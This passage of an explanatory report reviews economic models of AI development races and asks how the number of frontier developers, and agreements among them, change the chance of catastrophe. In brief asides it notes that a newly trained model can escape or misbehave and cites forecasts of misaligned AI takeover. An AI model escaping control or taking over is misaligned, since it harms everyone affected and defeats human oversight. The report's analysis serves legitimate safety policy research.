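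That small drop explains only part of the difference. The best of five weak teams is usually close to T, so it is nearly as careful as a strong team, while the better of two is often far below T. When the winner is below T, the chance of a disaster averages one in three with two teams and one in six with five.

The benefit doesn't last, because each extra team also raises T by e, so more capable teams start cutting corners. The risk is far higher with ten teams than with two. Between three and six teams, the risk doesn't change when nobody's capability is known, but it rises by 11 points when everybody's is.

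Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that encouraging teams to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce their number. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget how capable the others were.

### Only the winner's safety counts

In the model, a team that loses the race can't cause a disaster, however careless it was. But real developers test and release AI systems throughout the race, so a developer in fourth place could have a serious accident before anyone wins.

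Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed this assumption for a race between two states by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and enmity is at its maximum, equal weights halve the safety level that each state chooses, unless that level was already at the upper limit. Each state now gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, and the rest goes to a rival whose success it doesn't value.

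With more than two developers, this effect would add to the at-least-one effect. Armstrong and colleagues therefore probably understate how much additional teams raise the risk when losing teams can also cause catastrophes.

### All teams are alike

Every team draws its capability from the same range and suffers equally from a disaster. When capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends on Δ/e, and the second team is the only rival that affects it. Adding teams matters only because it makes the top two more likely to be close together. With μ = 2, the average gap between the top two is 0.67 for two teams, 0.5 for three and 0.29 for six.

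Anyone who could observe the actual gap would therefore not need to know how many teams there are. By the logic of the public-information case, OpenAI and Anthropic were in a two-team race in September 2026, and they would not have behaved differently if one of the six developers half a year behind them had dropped out. This assumes that the leaders care only about a rival's chance of winning. The model leaves out the possibility that a trailing developer could take their customers.

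Developers also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that autocracies may care less about casualties than democracies do. In their model, a state that cares less about a disaster chooses less safety, and its more careful rival responds by lowering its own. A careless entrant can therefore lead its rivals to be less safe too.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) varies which teams compete with which. It simulates populations of 100 to about 1,000 players who copy successful neighbours. Placing the players on a regular grid, each with four or eight neighbours, made almost no difference to how many worked unsafely. Unsafe work was much less common in networks where a few players had very many connections. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry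 through a small number of well-connected firms. That advice may suit the thousands of firms that adopt AI better than the developers, since in a network of five the number of connections can't vary much.

### The best score always wins

In the 2013 model, once the teams have received their capabilities, even the slightest lead guarantees a win, which makes small cuts to safety very tempting. Emery-Xu et al. let the trailing state sometimes win. If one state's score is higher by d, it wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−md)), where exp is the exponential function and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and 99 percent if m is 10. The 2013 model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

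Risk generally rises with m, because when m is low, cutting corners barely improves the odds of winning and so is worth less. Luck also changes the effect of making capabilities public. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only if m is above about 6. Below that, public capabilities are safer, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

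The paper illustrates the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed them. Instead of giving up, the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper's cases were chosen to show how the model works, so they do not test it.

The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed hands so often since 2024 that a small advantage seems to have decided very little. That suggests a low m so far, and a smaller temptation to cut corners than the 2013 model assumes. But if AI begins to speed up AI research, an early lead could become decisive and m would rise. Emery-Xu and colleagues think something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the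 uncertainty had shrunk, and American spending shifted from safety towards speed.

These results are for two states, so they can't show how much luck would reduce the difference between three and six developers. Other models have the same limit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players deciding when to deploy a dangerous technology, and acknowledges that the real race may have more. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the two players are a leader and a laggard. If they are only moderately hostile, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

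### Each team chooses once

In the 2013 model, teams choose a safety level once, at the start. They can't respond to a rival who cuts corners, and they can't drop out, even if there are so many teams that they have little chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this restriction but point out that most states have never started a nuclear weapons programme.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, replaced the single choice with a race of many rounds. In each round, a team either follows safety procedures, which costs money, or ignores them and moves faster (1.5 times as fast in their main example). A team that always ignores them loses everything with some probability, called the setback risk here. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more, rather than calculate an equilibrium.

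If the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, teams are better off all working safely whenever the setback risk is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. But safe work spreads by imitation only above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(1.5nH) for n teams, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Between the two thresholds, teams copy unsafe behaviour that leaves all of them worse off.

| Teams | Risk above which safe work is better for all | Risk above which safe work spreads |
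|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 6 | 33% | 95% |
| 20 | 33% | 99% |

The dangerous range grows from 55 points wide with three teams to 62 with six, and it can never exceed 67. Han and colleagues attribute the growth to the greater chance that at least one team in a large group ignores safety and wins. Three teams already produce most of that maximum width, so the number of teams matters less here than in the harsh case of the 2013 model.

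Letting teams respond to one another does not make a short race safer. Han and colleagues included a conditionally safe strategy, which starts safely and switches to unsafe work after a rival does, and the thresholds stayed the same. If the prize is far away, earnings along the way matter more, and safe and conditionally safe teams do much better. More teams again widen the range in which imitation leads to a worse result, but in a long race the problem is that teams are too cautious.

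That last finding is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The researchers measure welfare by the average earnings of the teams in the race, so harm to everybody else doesn't count. They also checked what happens if a setback costs the other teams some earnings, and the thresholds for the short race didn't change. But a loss of earnings is very different from a disaster that ends the race for everyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and other models from 2026 come closer to that case.

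### Every rival is equally unwelcome

The 2013 model uses a single level of enmity, e, for every pair of teams. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. If a developer fears only one of its five rivals, the field is less dangerous than a count of six developers suggests. And if enmity depends partly on how much the winner stands to gain, an agreement to share the gains could lower it for everyone.

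*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to the model. Under a windfall clause, an idea from earlier work by O'Keefe and others, developers promise to donate a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the winner has to give away a share t of the prize, the race behaves as if enmity were e(1 − t) ÷ (1 − td). Here d measures how much the firms dislike the donation, from 0 if it is as good as winning the money themselves to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster.

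If firms promise half of the prize and d is 0.2, an enmity of 1 falls to about 0.56. With μ = 2 and public capabilities, the risk falls from 53 to 34 percent with three teams and from 72 to 54 percent with six, so six teams with the clause are about as safe as three without it.

The incentive to sign also grows with the number of firms. Suppose that μ = 2, enmity is a more moderate 0.5, and firms decide whether to promise the whole prize before they know their capabilities. By Bova and colleagues' formula, two firms would both gain from the clause if d is below 0.42. The limit is 0.54 for three firms and 0.71 for six. With six firms, the race without a clause is so dangerous that they would accept even a donation they liked less than a rival's victory.

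Bova and colleagues warn against making a race more dangerous in order to persuade firms to sign. They also assume that the clause takes effect only if every firm joins, and their model treats persuading six firms as no harder than persuading three. The model also leaves out the possibility that the winner refuses to pay. The clause matters only if one developer becomes enormously rich, and by then that developer might be powerful enough to ignore a court.

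## Models from 2026 that vary the number of developers

In the 2013 race model, only the winner could cause a disaster, and each team chose its safety level once. Economists returned to the subject in 2026, and some of their models vary the number of developers. The results differ on whether adding a developer makes the race more dangerous, mainly because the models make different assumptions about how a newcomer affects the others.

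### A race through the takeoff period

Gan models what he calls the takeoff period, the months between when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research and when it outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe can happen only during this period.

Each developer has its own computing power, which doubles every six months. It divides this among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent, so a developer chooses only its research share, and customers get the rest. The developer can't change this choice during the period. The takeoff period lasts 18 months if half of all computing power goes to research and about 22 months if a quarter does. Better AI speeds up the research that improves it, so in the 18-month case the first half of the capability gain takes 15 months and the second half takes 3.

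Some of the hazard comes from having a capable model in use, and this part accumulates every month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose behaviour is still unknown. Safety research lowers both. In Gan's main case, a year of it at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore adds months of exposure but makes the models safer at each stage, and with Gan's numbers the benefit outweighs the added exposure. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only add exposure, and no developer in the model would want it.

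A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's future profits. If the period ends safely, each developer has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π, which represents commercial leadership. Each month that a developer arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by e^κ, and Gan sets κ at 0.075 in the main case. A developer a year ahead of two tied rivals then has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three were tied.

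### When a racing developer stops speeding up

Let N be the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate (how much less a profit is worth if it arrives a month later), and π = Π ÷ (Π + NB) the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn. Suppose all developers have chosen the same research share, and one considers finishing a month sooner. That developer compares three effects, each measured as a proportion of its expected earnings.

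- Danger rises. If every developer finished a month sooner, cumulative hazard would rise by an amount V, which Gan calls the value of a month. One developer's research carries 1/N of the industry's hazard, so finishing a month sooner on its own adds only V/N.
- Profits arrive sooner, which is worth r.
- The chance of winning the prize improves. At equal speeds each developer wins with probability 1/N, and a month's lead adds κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) to that. The prize is worth Nπ times what the developer expects to earn, so the gain is κ(N − 1)π/N.

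The developer keeps speeding up until the danger cancels the gains, at V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In Gan's calibration, V rises with the research share, so a larger right-hand side means a faster race. The main case has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize share of one half. The first term is then 0.75 percent a month and the second is 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent. At that point, if all three took one month longer, cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75 to about 73 percent, which is too small a reduction for any developer to give up its place in the race.

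A common rule sets one research share for all developers. They finish together, so speed doesn't improve anyone's chance of the prize, and the group takes into account all the hazard its research creates. The group stops at V = r, or 0.25 percent a month. This rule is best for the developers' joint profits, but it leaves out harm to everybody else, so a rule that included that harm would presumably be stricter.

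Adding a developer raises both terms in the racing condition. Each developer carries a smaller fraction of the hazard, so it ignores more of the danger from speeding up. Each also has one more rival to take the prize from.

### What the calibration shows for one to six developers

The table gives Gan's results for two to five developers. The rows for one and six follow from his formula. A single developer has no rival and bears all the hazard, so its condition is the same as the common rule's.

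| Developers | Value of a month at which they stop speeding up | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 6 | 14.0% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75 percent risk for three developers is an input to the model, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the example, three frontier companies go through an 18-month takeoff at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to about 40 percent under a stricter regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan used the 40 percent to work out how much safety research helps, then chose κ so that three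 racing developers would put half of their computing power into research. The model calculates how far the risk moves from 75 percent when the number of developers changes.

The risk stops rising at four developers because the model reserves 5 percent of computing power for safety, and four developers already use the other 95 percent for research. That leaves nothing for customers. Real developers need customers to pay for research, but the model doesn't count income earned during the takeoff period. Developers that valued this income would use less than 95 percent for research, and the risk could then differ between four developers and six.

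The 6 percent chance of catastrophe under the common rule is also doubtful, because it requires developers to cut research to almost nothing and spread the takeoff period over nearly six years. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent, only slightly lower than in a race between two developers.

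The risk depends about as much on how decisive a head start is (κ) as on the number of developers. With three developers, the risk would be 49 percent if κ were half as large, which is lower than the risk with two developers and the original κ. It would be 81 percent if κ were twice as large. If the prize did not depend on arrival dates at all, three developers would put only 0.33 percent of their computing power into research, and the risk would be 12 percent.

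Nobody has measured κ. Gan's value follows from the assumed 50 percent research share. With a 25 percent share, κ would be 0.061 and the risk with three developers would be 66 percent. The lead has changed often since 2024, which suggests that a head start of a few weeks has given developers little advantage so far.

The speed of takeoff also matters. If κ stays at 0.075 and a full-speed takeoff lasts 12 months or less, three developers already race at the 95 percent limit, so a fourth can't make them go faster. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, the three developers put a third of their computing power into research and the risk is 66 percent.

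### Whether a new developer adds hazard or divides it

In the main version of the model, a fixed amount of hazard is divided equally among the developers. If every developer keeps the same research share, six developers pose the same total risk as three. Another developer raises the risk only by making the others race harder. Gan chose this version to isolate the effect on incentives, not because he thinks a new developer brings no danger of its own.

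In the other version, each developer always carries one third of the original hazard, so three developers match the main case and six together carry twice the hazard at the same speed. The condition for stopping becomes V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π ÷ (Π + NB). The first term no longer depends on N, because a newcomer doesn't change how much of its own hazard a developer counts. When the prize is worth three times each developer's own business, the second term is largest at three developers. Beyond three, each developer has less chance of winning the prize and less reason to hurry, so five developers each choose a lower research share than three do. Gan reports that the total risk still rises with each added developer from one to five, because the added hazard outweighs the slower pace.

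Gan also refits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from forecasters' probability that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. He calls this a cautious lower case because catastrophe should be more likely given a full-speed takeoff than it is overall. A common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent.

He gives figures for the lower case only with three developers and shows the added-hazard results only in a chart. The table below fills the gaps by applying his formulas and interpolating between his published results, so the entries in its last three columns are approximate, except those for three developers.

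| Developers | 75% case, hazard divided | 75% case, hazard added | 25% case, hazard divided | 25% case, hazard added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 81% | 83% | 29% | 31% |
| 5 | 81% | 87% | 29% | 36% |
| 6 | 81% | 89% | 29% | 39% |
| 20 | 81% | 97% | 29% | 67% |

Going from three developers to six raises the risk by 4 to 6 percentage points if the new developers only divide the existing hazard, and by about 14 points if they add to it. This assumption therefore affects the increase more than whether the starting risk is 25 or 75 percent.

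Adding seems more accurate when a new company trains its own model, since that model can escape or misbehave regardless of what the others do. If most of the danger comes from flaws that all developers share, a newcomer adds less risk. Dividing fits better when an existing developer splits in two, although Gan's model would give each half as much computing power as the original had.

The drop from three developers to one is very large in every column. Part of it comes from assuming that a developer with no rivals cares only about the hazard and a 3 percent annual discount rate. A real monopolist might hurry for other reasons, such as impatient investors or a foreign competitor. The model also assumes that the monopolist is as skilled at safety as any other developer, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a single careless developer.

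The model doesn't work for starting risks much below 25 percent. Under about 12 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed 50 percent research share, because discounting and the ignored part of the hazard would already push developers past that share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for AI catastrophe, although those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

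### One developer's restraint, a common rule and audits

Gan finds that if one of three developers cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, the other two respond by cutting theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three followed the rule, it would fall to 6 percent, so one developer alone achieves about 27 percent of the possible reduction. With a milder limit of 10 percent research, the fraction is slightly larger, at about 30 percent. The risk is 68 percent if one developer adopts that limit and 52 percent if all three do.

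The 57 percent is close to the 53 percent for a race between two developers, so in this model a developer that nearly stops has almost the same effect as one that leaves the race.

Whether rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down or speeding up depends on the number of developers, N. Gan shows that they slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each developer's own business, and speed up if it is worth less. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, the ratio that Gan assumes, so the other two don't respond to a little restraint. The threshold rises to 15 for five developers and 24 for six, so in a larger field the prize has to be worth far more, relative to each developer's own business, before rivals slow down in response.

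Audits affect safety work without limiting speed. The White House Accord of September 2026, which six technology companies signed, takes this approach. To see how much audits could achieve, Gan models a requirement that every developer put more computing power into safety. At a 10 percent safety share, three racing developers raise their research share from 50 to 59 percent, and the risk is 67.5 percent. At a 25 percent safety share, they put the remaining 75 percent into research, and the risk is 53.6 percent. That reduces the risk about as much as removing one of the three developers. But combining the same safety share with a common rule on research would lower the risk to 4.1 percent.

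Developers also race faster if audits make safety research more productive. If each month of safety research yields 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same pace. But racing developers raise their research share to 61 percent, which brings the risk back up to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

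The number of developers would not matter if every developer published all its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer would bear its full share of the danger it added to the common frontier. The condition becomes V = r for any N, as under a common rule. Gan points out that in practice developers publish late and would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. He also leaves out users who might do harm with published capabilities, so this result only weakly supports releasing dangerous models.

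### A fixed pool of resources, split among more firms

In Gan's model, every newcomer has as much computing power as the other developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models an industry in which more firms share a fixed pool of resources. The firms race to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom if it wins.

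When the same pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. In this setting, an extra firm is harmful even though it adds no resources and no new danger of its own.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms. The expected value of reaching AGI, for the firm that gets there, is positive below that number and negative above it, but firms race even when it is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. She and her co-authors think this could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

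A much simpler contest shows what such a critical number can depend on. Suppose n firms race, a win without a disaster is worth v to the winner, and every firm loses D if the winner causes a disaster. The winner causes a disaster with probability d. If a firm spends 1 percent more on speed, its d rises by k percent.

- A firm that spends 1 percent more on speed becomes about 1 − 1/n percent more likely to win. Each extra win is worth (1 − d)v to it. The risk of disaster doesn't enter this gain, because it would be just as high if a rival won instead.
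- The same extra speed makes the firm's own wins more dangerous. The cost is kd(v + D), since a disaster takes away the prize and adds the loss.
- In equilibrium (1 − 1/n)(1 − d)v = kd(v + D).
- Winning is worth nothing when the possible prize and the possible loss balance, which means (1 − d)v = dD.

Combining the last two equations gives a critical number of firms equal to 1 ÷ (1 − k(1 + v/D)). If k(1 + v/D) is 1 or more, there is no critical number, and winning has positive value for any number of firms.

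The next table uses a prize of 1, a loss of 4, and k = 0.6. It assumes that a firm with no safety spending would have a 50 percent chance of disaster. The critical number is then exactly four.

| Firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Expected value of winning | Expected value if a rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 14% | 0.29 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 19% | 18% | 0.09 | −0.73 |
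| 4 | 22% | 20% | 0 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 24% | 21% | −0.05 | −0.84 |
| 6 | 25% | 22% | −0.09 | −0.87 |

With six firms, everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each firm would still rather win than have a rival win. The catastrophe is equally bad for a firm whether it wins or loses, so it doesn't affect this preference, much as in the two-player model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms in a similar position that would gladly stop together but don't want to stop first.

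The critical number is very sensitive to k. It falls to 2.7 if k is 0.5 instead of 0.6, so three firms are already too many, and it rises to eight if k is 0.7. When risk responds strongly to speed, firms are more careful, so it takes more of them to make winning a bad bet. A worse disaster lowers the critical number, to 2.9 when k is 0.6 and the loss is ten times the prize. This formula applies to the simplified contest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also let firms care about how soon AGI arrives, so the cutoff in their model could depend on other things. But the example suggests that a field of three to six firms could easily be above or below the critical number, and nobody has measured k or v/D for AI.

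Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the chance of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because developers can do more safety work, but raises it when there are more. Limiting access to chips could therefore reduce risk when there are many developers and increase it when there are few. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

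An extra developer can also reduce the risk if it is more cautious than the others. According to UChicago Harris, the economists see merit in a government project that puts safety ahead of speed, because private rivals would respond by being more careful. They expect the same response if a private firm could credibly commit to going slower. Gan's results are less encouraging, since the rivals in his model slow down only partly when one developer almost stops.

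### When two rivals are the worst number

Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, every player develops its own version of a technology and decides how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the product more competitive, but if anyone's technology passes some unknown threshold, everybody suffers a catastrophe. The least restricted version therefore determines the risk for all.

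Every player therefore ends up with the same restrictions. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival faces the same danger with a weaker product, so it loosens its restrictions until they match that rival's. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium, and Polborn focuses on whether safer ones also exist. They do if, by loosening a little further, the players would lose more from a lower chance of survival than they would gain in the contest.

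For the player who values winning most, the gain is proportional to απ(N − 1) ÷ (N(N + π)). Here π is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, not Gan's prize share, and α measures how much a stronger product improves the chance of winning. With π = 0.1 and α = 1, the expression equals 0.024 for two players, 0.022 for three, 0.016 for five and 0.005 for twenty. In a large field, a small advantage is unlikely to change who wins, so players have less reason to take the extra risk. Polborn concludes that two is the worst number of developers, because a single developer would be safer and further rivals reduce recklessness.

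This ordering depends on how the prize for winning compares with the loss from a catastrophe. By his formula, two players and three are equally bad when the prize equals the loss, and three are worse when the prize is larger. If a catastrophe means extinction, most people would value the prize at far less than the loss, so the ordering would hold. A leader who cared mainly about beating rivals might not value them that way.

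Polborn's result also assumes that the new player is no more reckless than the existing ones. Only the player with the highest valuation of winning affects the outcome, so one reckless entrant could outweigh the effect of a larger field. A larger field is also more likely to include at least one reckless developer.

His two models differ in what an extra rival does. In the 2025 model, imposing restrictions uses no resources, and a newcomer mostly lowers each player's chance of winning. In the 2026 model, a newcomer reduces every firm's share of a fixed pool, and money spent on speed can't go to safety. Frontier developers probably face both effects. Their spending on computing power grew with the number of competitors in the years covered by the earlier counts, so a strictly fixed pool describes the recent past poorly. A fixed pool would fit better if shortages of chips and power set the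 limit.

### Launching too early or waiting too long

Choi and colleagues study when firms release a finished product, whereas the papers so far study how fast developers work and how much care they take. In their two-period model, a firm can launch in the first period, or spend it testing and launch in the second with a better idea of whether its product is safe. Whoever launches first gets a larger market share and reveals whether its product is safe. The model has at most two firms, so it can't show what happens between three and six firms.

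A single firm has no rival to beat, but it may still launch at the wrong time for society because it pays for only part of the harm and collects only part of the benefit. Its choice matches society's only if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to its own liability equals the ratio of customers' gains to its profit. This seems unlikely for a firm whose liability is a tiny fraction of the harm from a catastrophe. Going down to one developer therefore removes competitive pressure without making the developer careful.

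Two firms may race to launch before testing is complete even though both would earn more by waiting. This is more likely when their technology is similar. Choi and colleagues also find cases in which either firm would wait if the other did, but would launch if it expected the other to. They call this a race driven by fear of missing out. Assuring each firm that the other will wait could be enough to prevent it, as in the two-developer example with distrustful customers.

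Competition can also make firms launch too late. If testing teaches them little, firms with similar products may each wait to learn from the other's launch. For a given first-mover advantage, the outcome depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. The firms launch too early when this risk is low, and may launch less than would be best for them jointly when it is higher. When the risk is high enough, neither launches first, whether they compete or cooperate.

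That last result is reassuring only if firms know how high the risk is, and learning from a launch is useful only if its harm can be undone. Choi and colleagues recommend reducing the advantage of being first and the similarity between products. They also doubt governments can change either much, so they see a case for regulating risky launches directly.

### What each model predicts for a shrinking field

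In the table, "many" means twenty developers. Some of Gan's percentages are the approximate values calculated above. The entries for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and for Polborn show only the direction of the effect, and Polborn's assume that the benefit of winning is smaller than the harm from a catastrophe.

| Model | From many developers to five | From five to three | From three to one |
|---|---|---|---|
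| Gan, 75% case, hazard divided | No change, at 81% | 81% to 75% | 75% to 6% |
| Gan, 75% case, hazard added | 97% to 87% | 87% to 75% | 75% to 4% |
| Gan, 25% case, hazard divided | No change, at 29% | 29% to 25% | 25% to 4% |
| Gan, 25% case, hazard added | 67% to 36% | 36% to 25% | 25% to 4% |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Safer, with more of the pool spent on safety | Safer, and winning may regain a positive value | Safer, because nobody else is racing |
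| Polborn | More reckless | More reckless | Worst at two, then safer at one |
| Choi and colleagues | Not covered | Not covered | Two to one only: no race to launch, but the remaining firm may still launch too early |

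## Whether three to six developers can agree to slow down

In Gan's model, one developer that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. If no law imposes a common rule, the developers have to agree on one, and the agreement will hold only if each expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. Economists have long studied this problem among sellers who all want to keep prices high.

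### Repeated competition

Suppose that n identical sellers charge the same high price and share a profit of M each year, so each earns M/n. A seller that cuts its price slightly takes every customer and earns almost M for a year. Its rivals then cut their prices to cost permanently, and no seller makes a profit again. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on next year's profit compared with this year's.

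- Keeping the agreement is worth M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals M ÷ (n(1 − δ)).
- Breaking it is worth M.
- Keeping it is at least as good if n(1 − δ) is 1 or less, which means that δ is at least 1 − 1/n.

A cheater gains the same M however many sellers there are, but an honest seller's share shrinks as n grows. The "year" in the calculation stands for the time rivals need to notice the cheating and respond. The last column of the table shows how long that can take if a seller values profit a year from now at 74 percent of profit today.

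| Sellers | Lowest weight on the future | Longest delay before rivals respond |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 28 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 16 months |
| 4 | 0.75 | 12 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 9 months |
| 6 | 0.83 | 7 months |
| 20 | 0.95 | 2 months |

Three to six sellers could therefore keep an agreement quite easily if they could see one another's prices. The weight a developer puts on the future also has to reflect the chance that there is no next round. If a developer sees a 40 percent chance that its lead will settle the race before anyone can respond, that weight can be at most 0.6, which is enough to sustain an agreement between two developers but not among three.

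Unequal shares make an agreement harder to keep because the member with the smallest share has the strongest reason to cheat. A seller that receives a share s of the joint profit must place a weight of at least 1 − s on future profit to keep the agreement. If developers shared the gains in proportion to their computing power at the end of 2025, OpenAI would need a weight of 0.72. SpaceXAI would need 0.90, the same as each seller in an agreement among ten equal sellers.

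An agreement to slow AI development differs from price collusion in at least two ways. A developer that cheats gains less than a seller that cuts its price, because being slightly faster doesn't win every customer. But a seller can match a lower price overnight, whereas a developer that has fallen behind may need months to catch up.

Shared danger also changes the punishment for cheating. In the earlier safety-testing example, two careful developers earn 3 each, two careless ones earn 2 each, and a lone cheater earns 4 while its victim earns 1. The lowest weight on the future that sustains cooperation is the gain from cheating divided by the gap between the cheating and punishment payoffs, (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 2), or 0.5. If short testing on both sides is more dangerous and each developer earns only 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.4, so the danger makes cooperation easier to sustain. If each earns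 only 0.5, the victim does better by staying careful and earning 1, so its threat to retaliate is not credible.

The formula also shows only when an agreement can last. Sellers patient enough to keep one may still never reach it.

### Number effects in theory and in the laboratory

Reinhard Selten's *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, Where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many* (1973) is the classic source for the idea that a few extra competitors can make cooperation collapse. The model is theoretical, although experimenters often cite it. Firms first decide whether to join a cartel. Members then set binding output quotas, while the other firms choose their own output.

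A simplified version of the arithmetic shows why four firms is the threshold. If a monopolist would earn 100, n firms that all join the cartel earn 100/n each. If one firm stays out, the cartel does best by producing as much as a monopolist would, and the outsider earns 25 however many firms are inside. With four firms, each also earns 25 by joining, so none gains by leaving. With five, each earns 20 by joining, and with six about 17, so each would rather stay out while the others hold back. If one of five stays out, it earns 25 and the four members earn 12.5 each.

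Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler ran the comparison with people in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004). Participants acted as firms in markets of two, three, four or five, and repeatedly chose how much to produce. If perfect competition would lead to 100 units, firms that maximised their joint profit would produce 50. Firms that each maximised their own profit would produce a total of 67 in a market of two, 75 with three, 80 with four and 83 with five. Pairs sometimes colluded. Groups of three tended to produce the amount expected when each firm maximises its own profit. Groups of four and five never colluded, and some came close to perfect competition.

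The boundary between few and many therefore falls inside the range of three to six. AI developers have an advantage over the groups in these experiments because they can discuss their plans in public and write rules. But a developer can also hide its strongest model for months, whereas firms in the experiments learn what the market produced after every round.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an AI race in its subject. In it, language models played a version of the many-round race that Han and colleagues simulated, with unsafe work again 1.5 times as fast as safe work. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The leader wins a prize of 100 but risks losing everything, and that risk grows with its share of unsafe rounds.

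In two-player races, the share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe work 33 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people in an earlier experiment with the same game. People were more likely to choose unsafe work when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it. Both tendencies would strain an agreement to slow down, because one developer's lapse would make others more likely to follow, and a developer that was behind would be tempted to break the agreement first.

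Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five copies of a model. GPT-5-nano worked unsafely 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither rate rises steadily with the number of companies, and the gap between the two models is several times larger than any effect of adding a competitor. But this is weak evidence about the effect of numbers, because each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. Another small model, tested on its understanding of the game, recalled the rules almost perfectly but worked out the next state correctly only 22 percent of the time. The game also leaves out shared catastrophe, since a company's unsafe work can destroy only its own earnings.

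### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

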